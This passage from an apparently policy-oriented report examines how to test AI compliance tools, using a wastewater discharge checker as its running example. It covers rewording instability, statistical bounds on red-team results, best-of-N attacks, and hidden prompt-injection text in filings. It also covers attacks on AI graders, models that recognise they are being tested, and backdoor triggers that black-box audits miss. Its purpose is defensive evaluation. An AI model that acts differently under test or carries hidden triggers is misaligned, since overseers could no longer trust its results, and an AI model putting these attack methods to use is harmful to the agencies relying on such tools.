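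| Model | No opinion | Pupil | Law student | Lawyer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farui | 84.9% | 74.3% | 67.6% | 66.0% | 55.5% |
| Baichuan2 | 77.7% | 71.1% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 62.7% |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4% | 64.2% | 57.6% | 49.7% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3, Chinese version | 67.9% | 42.3% | 40.7% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 54.7% | 51.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |

The last two columns may be swapped, because the paper's list of inserted sentences labels the lawyer's opinion "judge" and the judge's opinion "lawyer". Either way, even a schoolchild's opinion lowered every model's accuracy, and professional opinions lowered it further. Farui, a model built for legal work, started with the highest accuracy and still lost up to 29 points.

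All five models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about the tools an agency would buy in late 2026. The test design is still useful because filings contain many opinions about what the law requires. A test for the discharge tool could add a sentence in which a consultant states that the factory complies, while keeping the reading of 42 mg/l in the filing.

Hu and colleagues also replaced words with synonyms. Replacing ordinary words with everyday synonyms hardly affected accuracy, but accuracy fell by 5 to 10 per cent of its original level when words describing elements of the offence were replaced with synonyms supplied by legal experts. The models may have handled legal vocabulary poorly, but some of the experts' synonyms may also have changed the meaning slightly. The article itself doesn't report how often the experts agreed, so readers can't distinguish between the two explanations.

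Another inserted sentence said that the defendant had previously committed a different offence. Hu and colleagues treat this as irrelevant, because an earlier crime doesn't affect which charge fits the present facts. Chen and colleagues include repeat offending among the changes that should alter the answer, because their models also identify the provisions that govern sentencing. Both are right, because the same sentence can be irrelevant to one output and decisive for another. A list of meaning-preserving changes therefore has to specify the decision as well as the rule.

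### When answers change without any change in the facts

A changed decision after a meaning-preserving edit counts against a tool only if the tool would have repeated its original decision on the unedited text. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 questions to three models 20 times each, with identical wording and the settings that should make answers most repeatable. The questions came from US appeals in which one judge had dissented. Claude 3.5 named different winners across runs on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. A legal expert who compared conflicting answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how the model weighed the arguments.

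If a tool gives its more common answer with probability *s*, the chance that two runs on the same text disagree is

2*s*(1 − *s*).

If a model favours one party in 14 of 20 runs of the same question, the chance that two runs disagree is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent, even when the wording stays the same. A tester who reworded the question once and saw the decision flip would therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of the rewording.

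The remedy is to first run the unaltered documents again and measure how often the outcome changes. In the earlier example, swapping letters changed the outcome for 16 of 1,000 discharge reports. If a second run on the original reports changes ten outcomes, the typos probably account for only about six. The ten changes still matter to the factories concerned, but they are evidence that the tool is unreliable, not that it is sensitive to typos.

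Rewording a question can affect a model's answer more than repeating it does. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models about 138 insurance claims in nine ways, for example by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" or asking whether the model disagreed that the policy covered the loss. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim produced the same judgement under all nine phrasings. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and some phrasings would confuse people too. GPT-4, the most capable model, gave the same judgement under at least eight of the nine phrasings for 68 of the 138 claims.

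This instability matters most for AI output offered as evidence, because the party offering it chooses the question. A factory can't rewrite the agency's instructions to the discharge model, so the agency can settle on one phrasing and test it.

Newer models seem less sensitive to rewording. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, in which GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, although its judgements still didn't match people's closely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each kept the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded scenarios. Those scenarios posed moral rather than legal questions, and ten pairs are too few to estimate precisely how often rewording changes a verdict.

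Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, provide evidence that models can also respond to relevant changes. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Language models were right 88 per cent of the time, lawyers 59 per cent and lay people about half the time. Different models given different instructions kept giving the same answer. When the researchers changed other terms, the predictions moved in the direction the new terms implied. But where the parties had agreed something unusual, the models were right only about 60 per cent of the time. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals. A compliance tool that relies on what documents usually contain could miss an unusual clause that matters, even though, unlike in the study, the clause would be in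 the text.

Some variation may reflect real disagreement about the law. Techdirt reported that the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom was "initially spooked" when models gave slightly different answers to the same question about the meaning of "physical restraint", but later came to see the variation as unremarkable. *Traditional and Computational Canons* reports that leading models predict how far people agree on the meaning of a legal text about as well as judges do, but no better. For an agency, variation on a contested question is a reason to send the case to a person, while variation on a question with a clear answer, such as whether 42 is more than 30, is a fault.

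### Who could write the list

For the discharge limit, the environmental agency could write a usable list in a few days with the help of a chemist, an inspector and a lawyer. The changes that should never affect the finding would include changes of font, invisible characters and misspellings that leave only one possible substance. The changes that should alter it would include those that take the reading across the limit and those that replace one regulated substance with another. The agency would leave all other changes unlabelled and exclude them from the pass mark. Factories should be able to comment, because an agency might class an explanation about a faulty meter as irrelevant when a court would accept it as a defence. The provider should advise on what is technically possible but not have the final say, since it has an incentive to list only changes its tool can handle.

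Rules with vague terms will have shorter lists of changes that should leave the decision unchanged. A tribunal that decides whether a contractor has justified an abnormally low bid may be influenced by how confidently the contractor explains its costs, and lawyers may disagree about whether it should be. Contract review has no single rule, so the firm's own lawyers would have to write a list for each type of clause.

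Fixed tests depend most on the list, because it defines what counts as an error. They also need its second half, or a tool that never changes its answer will pass. Mathematical guarantees would have to replace "any six edits" with a set of permitted changes that excludes changes to numbers, units and words such as "not". The guarantee would then no longer cover the 4.2 mg/l report, but it would also offer no protection against an attacker who tampers with the numbers. If the list is short, a program could try every permitted change to a report.

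Under a documented process, the provider would record the list, who approved it and which changes it left unlabelled. Red teams need less, because they only have to agree that an inspector reading the visible page would see a breach. They still need a rule for telling misleading explanations from legitimate ones, since an explanation that would rightly persuade an inspector is not an attack.

Testing whether a tool can ignore "suspened" and notice 4.2 doesn't require a complete list of the details that matter. Supporters of procedural safeguards can argue that trying to specify those details in advance is misplaced, because lawyers discover them by arguing about actual cases, as they did over the Maine comma. That is a good reason not to attempt a complete list for a vague rule, but it is not a good reason to skip these tests. The safeguards depend on similar judgements anyway, because an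 agency that cleans documents before they reach the model has already decided that what it removes doesn't matter.

### Whether experts would agree

The nearest evidence comes from the confidentiality agreements. Two annotators trained in formal reasoning decided whether a clause implied a statement, contradicted it or did neither, and Wang and colleagues report that they agreed on 81.0 per cent of the examples. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.627. It is defined as

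*κ* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance. The two figures imply a *c* of about 49 per cent, so the annotators achieved a little under two-thirds of the possible improvement on chance.

Most of their disagreements were about whether a clause supported a statement or left it open. One clause covered all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Under the study's strict definition, this didn't imply that confidential information may include spoken information, because that required an unstated assumption. Many lawyers would say that it plainly did. When Wang and colleagues applied the strict definition to 400 examples from an existing collection, they changed 109 labels. A standard would therefore have to state whether "same meaning" refers to strict logic or to how a competent official would apply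 the rule. For a compliance tool it should be the second, because the tool is supposed to support the official's decision.

These annotators judged what a clause implies, which is harder than judging whether an edit matters. To settle the question, a study would show specialists pairs of documents and ask whether the change between them should alter the decision, allowing "cannot tell" as an answer. It should cover at least three rules, such as a numerical limit, a filing deadline and a test of reasonableness, and include both lawyers who usually act for agencies and lawyers who usually act against them. The specialists should work separately, without seeing any tool's output, and judge some pairs again a month later to measure each person's consistency. With 400 pairs per rule, an agreement rate of 90 per cent would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

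The researchers should then use the disagreements to write a guide, and give it to new specialists with new pairs. If agreement on the reasonableness test rose from 75 to 95 per cent, the problem would have been unclear instructions, and a committee could write the list. If agreement stayed at 75 per cent, a fixed test for that rule would have to leave out the disputed changes, and the agency would need people to decide the cases that depend on them.

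## How far a measured failure rate predicts failure against a determined party

Once an agency has decided which answers are wrong, its testers can count them. Suppose they give the discharge model 300 manipulated reports that each show a breach, and it flags every one. The agency can then calculate how high the model's true failure rate on such reports might still be. It is much harder to infer from that figure how likely a factory determined to get a false pass is to succeed.

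### What 300 clean tests can rule out

If the model fails on a share *p* of such reports, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

With no failures in 300 tests, *p* is just under 1 per cent, and with none in 3,000 it is just under 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the exact minimums for bounds of 1 and 0.1 per cent at 299 and 2,995 tests. A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers would then need 473 tests in total, with no second failure, to lower it to 1 per cent. They have to choose the number of tests in advance, because stopping as soon as the figure looks good would bias it.

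If the 300 were ordinary reports, of which 5 per cent showed a breach, only 15 would test whether the model misses breaches. Even if it caught all 15, its true miss rate could still be as high as 18 per cent.

### Versions of the same report

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but testers often make many versions of a few documents. If the model copes with one version of a report, it will probably cope with the next. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. For groups of *m* related tests, where *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group,

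effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Suppose the 300 tests are ten versions each of 30 reports. If *ρ* is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 158 independent tests, and the bound rises from 1 to 1.9 per cent. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 55, and the bound is 5.3 per cent. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends calculating the published figure with a statistical model of the correlation.

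A red team's attempts are even more closely related, because each builds on the last. Kaur counts an expert's 100 versions of a report, each adjusted to the previous answer, as one trial. A failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a tool is strong if the team nearly always breaks weak tools and rarely breaks strong ones. Suppose it breaks 90 per cent of weak tools and 10 per cent of strong ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against a strong tool as against a weak one. If it breaks 85 per cent of strong tools instead of 10, it is only one and a half times as likely to fail. The agency therefore needs to know how often the team breaks both weak and strong reference tools. Kaur notes that laboratories often build weak reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

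### A hundred tries at 1 per cent

If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has an 11 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 12 tries and a 63 per cent chance in 100. At 0.1 per cent per try, the chance reaches 95 per cent after 2,995 tries. The agency needs the same number of tests without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 0.1 per cent, because the calculation is the same. However many clean tests the agency runs, it can't rule out a failure rate that would give an attacker a 95 per cent chance of succeeding in the same number of tries.

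Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much repeating a request can raise the failure rate. They sent 50 harmful requests once each to a small version of Llama 2, an old open model, and none produced a harmful answer. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged. Half of the requests produced a harmful answer at least once, according to an AI grader. The researchers also read the answers informally and put the share at about 42 per cent.

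A factory can practise in private on the commercial model the agency rents, using instructions like the agency's. It can test thousands of versions of its report and file only one that worked. At one cent per run, 3,000 attempts would cost €30. The agency receives a single report and can't count or limit the attempts behind it.

How much the factory gains from this depends on why the tries differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated attempts count separately only if they differ, and that the difference can come from the text or from randomness in the system. If a version passed in private only by luck, the agency's own run is a new random draw and will probably flag it. The factory needs a wording that works nearly every time, so it would test each promising version repeatedly before filing. A litigant who offers the AI output itself as evidence needs only one lucky run,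 so a 1 per cent chance per run becomes a 63 per cent chance after 100 private runs.

A factory that wants to reuse a misleading wording also needs it to keep working. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes success in at least one attempt from success in every attempt. A wording that misleads the model 90 per cent of the time has only a 28 per cent chance of working every month for a year.

The formula also assumes that every report is equally vulnerable. Suppose 2 per cent of reports give an attacker a 50 per cent chance per try and the rest give none. The average is still 1 per cent, but 100 tries would succeed on only 2 per cent of the reports. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by letting the chance of success vary from case to case. A tester can do the same only by trying each report many times.

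### Inputs that the attacker selects

The upper bound applies only to reports drawn in the same way as the test set. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test set to real use, a clean test result puts no limit on failures in use. The bound could be correct even if the model failed on a kind of report that testers almost never generate but a factory files every month. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues found such inputs for defences that had done well on fixed tests.

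Kaur also measured how closely two public test sets of harmful requests resemble 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical, the test requests scored about 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the real ones. But the real requests came mostly from ordinary users, so the gap doesn't show that the test sets are unlike real attacks.

Research on AI systems that grade text provides more evidence that an attacker can search for such inputs on a substitute model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a program used a small open model to search for phrases that raise the score of any text. Phrases of as few as four words also worked on larger models, including GPT-3.5. In another experiment it describes, attacks developed on one open model succeeded on others 50 to 63 per cent of the time.

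### One test, several failure rates

Suppose a red team makes 20 attempts on each of 50 discharge reports that show a breach, with the attempts divided equally among four kinds of attack. It gets 30 false passes on 12 reports, and 22 of the 30 come from hidden false readings. It then plays the competitor, making 20 attempts on each of 50 clean reports, and gets five false flags on four reports.

| What the testers count | Count | Rate |
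|---|---|---|
| All wrong results, per attempt | 35 of 2,000 | 1.75% |
| False clearances, per attempt | 30 of 1,000 | 3.0% |
| False clearances, per attempt, worst kind of attack | 22 of 250 | 8.8% |
| False clearances, per report | 12 of 50 | 24% |
| False accusations, per attempt | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |
| False accusations, per report | 4 of 50 | 8% |

If the pass mark were 5 per cent, the provider could advertise a pass and a critic could call the tool unfit, and both would be reporting the test accurately. The 24 per cent figure is the most relevant for a factory that practises in private, because the factory discards every attempt that fails. That figure is uncertain because the test used only 50 reports. Its 95 per cent upper bound is about 36 per cent, and that bound applies only to 20 attempts of these four kinds.

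Published results can leave out the figure a user needs. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, but the report counted prompts rather than responses, so readers cannot calculate how often a single response was harmful.

### AI systems as graders

Testers often use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. This grader does much the same job as a compliance tool, because both judge text whose writer may want a particular verdict. Research on how to mislead graders is therefore relevant to compliance tools as well as to the tests.

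In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (June 2025), Li, Xu and colleagues tested 15 attacks on AI graders; a later revision added GPT-5. The researchers inserted text meant to influence the grader into deliberately poor answers, then checked whether the score rose by more than any change in quality justified. On translations, an attack that combined several simple tricks succeeded 95 per cent of the time. When the grader had to choose between the poor translation and a good one, the same attack led it to choose the poor one 51 per cent of the time.

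Failure rates varied widely around their averages. Attacks on one grader, JudgeLM-13B, succeeded 62 per cent of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 27 to 96 per cent depending on the attack. Failure rates also depended on the grader's instructions. Under one attack, the small model Mistral-7B chose wrongly 37.5 per cent of the time with one set of instructions and 96 per cent with another. With a third set, which the researchers had optimised for robustness, the rate was 14 per cent.

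The measured failure rate depends on what counts as a successful attack. Attacks raised GPT-5's scores 83 per cent of the time, but the average rise was equivalent to only about 1.2 points out of ten. For a compliance tool that passes or flags a document, a small rise matters only if it moves the score past the threshold. Li and colleagues did not let attackers adapt to a known defence, so their figures could understate what a determined party would achieve.

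A spring 2026 survey by Al Masoud and colleagues selected 45 studies from 863. In one of them, attacks succeeded 50 to 68 per cent of the time against open models and 27 to 44 per cent of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old. In another, openings as trivial as "Thought process:" led graders to accept wrong answers up to 80 per cent of the time.

Graders also make mistakes when nobody is targeting them. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses that an automated grader had counted as successful attacks, and judged 5,205 of them harmless. Four other graders did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. Their scores probably exaggerate the problem, because the sample left out the many responses that the original grader had classed as harmless, including obvious refusals. The 5,205 false alarms are still a serious problem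 for anyone who relies on attack success rates from the original grader.

Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If a grader wrongly counts 1 per cent of harmless responses as successes, 100 harmless responses will produce at least one false success 63 per cent of the time, so a poor grader can make a sound tool fail certification. In one comparison in the same study, the attack with the most attempts ranked best before a correction for the grader's errors and worst after it.

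Using several graders helps with some errors. Al Masoud and colleagues report that committees of seven different models reduced the success of injected instructions to between 10 and 19 per cent. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by contrast, found that graders often agreed on the wrong answer. Both results are plausible, since a trick that works on one model may fail on another, while a response that merely sounds harmful can mislead them all. A tool that summarises contracts has no simple automatic check like the one for the discharge model, so its testers should have people mark a random sample of the results, including attacks that appear to have failed.

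### Comparing rates from different tests

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate the same quantity and the tests measure it accurately. They re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89 per cent for one attack on Llama 2 and 31 per cent for another, but the first attack was given 392 attempts at each request and the second was given one.

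They also took a set of requests from a different study and ran each one 50 times, with no attack and with the model's randomness set high. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks in that study had scored 88 per cent, although with a slightly different grader. A red team's results therefore need a baseline of repeated runs, as typo tests do, with as many runs of each unaltered report as the attackers had attempts. If the discharge model passed 10 per cent of the unaltered breach reports at least once in 20 runs, the attacks would account for only 14 of the 24 percentage points in the table.

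Grader errors can also make equally robust tools look different. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader is right 80 per cent of the time about both, but the measured success rates are 60 and 46 per cent. This happens if the grader counts 90 per cent of successful attacks and 30 per cent of failed ones as successes for one system, and 76 and 16 per cent for the other. Testers would have to check the grader separately on each tool's output, since its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

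Nguyen and colleagues found even larger effects when they tried eight attacks on three small models. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0 per cent when the grader counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7 per cent when a language model judged whether the response was useful. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. In another comparison, one attack succeeded 64 per cent of the time and another 32 per cent, but these rates changed to 16 and 66 per cent when the researchers changed the number and arrangement of attempts. They don't claim statistical significance for these differences, but a 93-point gap between two graders is unlikely to be due to chance.

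A buyer therefore can't conclude that a tool with a 3 per cent failure rate in one laboratory's tests is safer than a tool with a 10 per cent rate in another's. The failure limit that Levy and Perl want regulators to set would mean little unless the regulator also specified the number of attempts, the grader and the unit in which failures are counted.

### Test documents the model has already seen

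If a test set is public, its documents can end up in a later model's training data. The model may then pass because it was trained on those documents, even if it cannot resist similar attacks in new ones, so 300 clean results would show little about its performance on other documents. This can happen without the provider being dishonest, because developers collect much of their training text from the web. News reports have already printed some of the hidden commands from Brazilian courts.

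Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access, and that testers report the difference between a model's results on known and new kinds of attack. A certifier could check for contamination by writing 300 new reports to the same specification as the public ones. If the model failed on none of the public reports and 12 of the new ones, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 4,000 times. The new reports might happen to be harder, so the certifier should also try both sets on a model that predates the public set.

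The test documents are hard to keep secret when the tool runs on the provider's computers, because every test sends the provider a copy. The contract would have to forbid the provider from keeping the documents or training on them, and the certifier would need new documents for the next round of testing.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Because the models were asked directly, these figures don't show whether a model considers the question unprompted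 or acts on the answer.

Evidence from inside the models suggests that they distinguish test prompts from real ones even when they are not asked to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could tell the two apart using the internal values of each of six models. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs so often included remarks that it was being tested.

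Studies disagree about how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested also changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. None of this work concerned compliance tools. The danger for an agency would be a model that looks for hidden text more carefully when a report resembles a test than when it resembles routine work.

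The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that the developer's model mentioned being tested at similar rates in safety tests and in real use, except in the test of attempts to get round its safeguards. The exception is a concern because that kind of test is the most like an attack on a compliance tool. The report also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

To make a test harder for the model to recognise, an agency can take real discharge reports, make one change to each and mix them into the ordinary monthly batch. The model then has few clues that it is being tested, apart from the attack itself. If the model resists the same manipulated reports less often in the live batch than in the laboratory, the laboratory result is too favourable.

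### Comparing test scores with manipulation in use

It is unclear whether anyone has compared pre-deployment robustness scores with the manipulation later discovered in use. Such a comparison needs records of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a simulation that estimates yearly risk from the effort and success of test attackers. Only records from actual use could show whether that forecast is right.

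A study that followed about 20 compliance tools at different agencies for two years could settle how well measured failure rates predict failure against a determined party. Before each tool went into use, one laboratory would give it the same three tests: random typos, a fixed set of known attacks, and a red-team evaluation with a set budget. The laboratory would withhold the scores from the agencies and from the people who later looked for manipulation.

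Those people would read a random sample of the documents that each tool had cleared, together with the original files, and pick out the ones that should have failed. They would then make a copy of each without any hidden or suspicious text, and run the same version of the tool several times on both the original and the copy. If the tool consistently passed the original and flagged the copy, they would count the case as manipulation, and otherwise as an ordinary error. They would need a similar check on flagged documents to find false accusations.

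The sample would have to be large. If 1 per cent of filers tried to mislead a tool and a tenth of them succeeded, one document in 1,000 would contain a successful manipulation, and readers would need to check about 10,000 documents per tool to find ten such cases. They could reduce the work by reading every file that a scanner marked as suspicious and a smaller random share of the rest, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The researchers should also record failed attempts, since a tool might suffer few successful attacks only because few people had a reason to try.

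The main question would be whether the tools that scored best before deployment also had the lowest share of successful attempts against them. With 20 tools, a rank correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance. If the red-team scores predicted the order and the typo scores did not, there would be good reason for a standard to require red-team testing. If none of the scores predicted it, the case for relying on procedural safeguards would be much stronger.

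Brazil's STJ could begin on a smaller scale with the 40 or more filings in which it has found hidden commands. It could run them through several tools with known test scores and check whether the tools rank in the same order as they did on the tests. This would cover only detected attempts, so the most skilful attacks would probably be missing.

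## Who should test, and how long a certificate stays valid

A failure rate describes how one version of a tool performed in one group's tests. Anyone who relies on it needs to know whether the testers had a reason to find few failures, and whether the tool, the law or the attackers have changed since.

### Four possible testers

Under the AI Act, providers will assess most high-risk compliance tools themselves. An accredited laboratory, a public body or the agency that uses the tool could test it instead. The table compares the four possible testers for the discharge model.

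| Tester | Access | Cost | Skill | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Everything except the inside of a model it rents | Low, as part of development | Knows the tool, may lack skilled attackers | Sells the tool |
| Agency | Its own instructions, reports and reviewers | Staff time, repeated at every agency | Knows how factories write, has few AI specialists | Chose the tool and has to defend its decisions |
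| Accredited laboratory | Whatever the contract allows | Fees | High, if accreditation tests for it | Wants repeat business from whoever pays |
| Public body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Public budget | Depends on competing with private salaries | Small, except when it tests another public body's tool |

Even an outside laboratory depends on the provider if the provider chooses and pays it. Evidence of the effect comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had independent teams repeat the measurements. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements found 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from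 a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit.

A certification scheme could copy this. The provider would pay a fee into a fund, the regulator would pick the laboratory, and a second laboratory would retest perhaps one tool in ten. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a further safeguard, which is to accredit auditors at several levels, with specialist endorsements. Accreditation addresses whether a laboratory is competent, but an accredited laboratory that needs the provider's next contract still has a reason to be lenient. The paper also warns that legal liability could deter auditors from doing the work.

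Agencies that use the same product would spend less if they shared part of the testing. At €150 an hour, the 200 hours of attacks suggested for the discharge model would cost €30,000. If 20 agencies use the product, one laboratory could attack the shared model and text-extraction software for all of them, at €1,500 each. Each agency would still have to test its own instructions, kinds of report and reviewers, because a central laboratory would not have access to them.

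### What testers miss from outside the model

A tester with black-box access can send documents to a tool and read its answers, but can't examine the model's internal values or training data. This access is enough to measure how often a team with a stated budget gets a false pass, but it is a poor way to find deliberately hidden behaviour. For example, a dishonest developer could train the discharge model to pass any report that contains a particular five-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ such phrases, so a tester would almost certainly never try the right one.

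*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which four teams tried to discover the hidden objective a model had been trained to pursue. Three teams could inspect the model's internals and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. One failure is weak evidence that the extra access matters, and the training data may have helped the other teams more than the internals did.

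*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), a position paper, argues that verifying high-stakes safety claims requires studying a model's internals, though such study is not yet sufficient. It calls for outside testers to have structured access, meaning controlled access to more than the model's answers. Whether the certifier of a compliance tool needs this access depends on what the certificate states. A certifier with only black-box access can state how many reports a red team got past the tool, but should not state that the tool contains no secret trigger, because that claim requires examining the internals.

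The provider often lacks this access too, because it rents the model. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider could use that agreement to get access for an outside laboratory, but the rule doesn't mention laboratories.

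### Too few assessors in 2026

Europe is short of people to do independent testing. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects authorities may not be able to start designating notified bodies under the AI Act until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate them and assess the products before the August 2028 deadline, and Team-NB predicts bottlenecks. Its members would benefit from more time, but they already have a backlog. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release from a company that sells them software, cites a European Commission survey in which 71 per cent of respondents said getting a medical device certificate takes more than 13 months.

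Public bodies are also short of staff. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reported in September that 36 officials were enforcing the Act at EU level, and that eight think tanks had asked for 160 by 2030. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares the EU's AI Office with METR, a private evaluation organisation that employs 30 people for a much narrower range of work. National authorities will supervise most compliance tools, so these figures are better evidence of a general shortage than of its exact size.

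Suppose 500 compliance tools each needed 200 hours of attacks a year and another 200 hours of preparation, checking and reporting. At 1,600 working hours per person, the work would take 125 full-time people. Requiring an outside red team for every tool would therefore lead to long queues or hurried tests. It would be better to reserve outside red teams for the tools whose errors do the most harm, and have the agencies run inexpensive fixed tests on the rest.

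### A scheme with 95 methods

Assessors also lack agreed methods. Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed a certification scheme with CertX, a Swiss certification company, and describe it in *AI Assessment in Practice*. They analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents and found no clear instructions on which methods and metrics to use. So they evaluated 95 technical methods for assessing properties such as transparency, robustness and security. They chose 50 for practical trials, based on relevance, running time, and the information and computing power each method needs.

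The scheme turns legal requirements into objectives, and each objective into "means of compliance", which can be processes, documents or technical methods. It has 36 objectives for reliability and five for cybersecurity. One objective is to define performance metrics, and one way to meet it is to justify the choice of metrics. The applicant still chooses the metrics, but the justification makes that choice visible.

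Forster and colleagues tried their workflow on two image tasks, classifying skin lesions and detecting vehicles on construction sites. They note that developers built the available attack software with little regard for regulation, so it is unclear whether it suits compliance assessment. They add that large language models will need new requirements and methods. An environmental agency could use the workflow to organise its evidence, but would still have to design its own tests for hidden text.

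A completed catalogue also has no legal force. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) applies a similar catalogue, from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute, to software that recognises emotions in faces, and concludes that this does not replace the Act's conformity assessment. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the Commission had cited the first harmonised standard under the Act by early December 2026, and that standard covers quality management. Providers can therefore be presumed to manage quality properly before any harmonised standard covers resistance to attack.

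The rules for harmonised standards may also favour simple tests. The European Commission says its checklist for reviewing draft standards includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A typo test meets those criteria easily, but a red-team evaluation doesn't, because two teams can get different results. A standard for red-teaming would therefore have to make the procedure reproducible while allowing for variation in the findings.

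### Events that make a result out of date

A supplier can replace a model without changing its name or interface. The new model may respond very differently to altered text, as two successive versions of Qwen did in the typo tests. Agencies can often rent a dated version that doesn't change, but suppliers eventually withdraw old versions.

An agency can look for unannounced changes by running the same 200 reports through the tool every week. If repeated runs normally change 1 per cent of the findings, eight or more would change by chance in only about one week in 1,000. If a new version changes 5 per cent, the agency has roughly a four-in-five chance of seeing at least eight changes in any one week. The 200 reports should include some old attacks, since a new model could handle ordinary reports as the old one did and still be easier to mislead.

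The agency may rewrite the tool's instructions. In the study by Ioannou and colleagues, rewriting instructions changed accuracy by as much as 22 points. Factories may also begin to file spreadsheets instead of PDFs. Spreadsheets can have hidden columns and comments, and a cell can display 42 while storing 24, so tests on PDFs provide little evidence of how the tool will handle spreadsheets.

A change in the law alters the right answers. If the limit falls from 30 to 25 mg/l, the testers' answer key is wrong for every reading between those values. A newly published attack changes neither the tool nor the right answers. The old result still accurately describes what the testers found, but it is a worse guide to what a factory can do to fool the tool.

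### Substantial modification, and the FDA's plans for updates

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications. A deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

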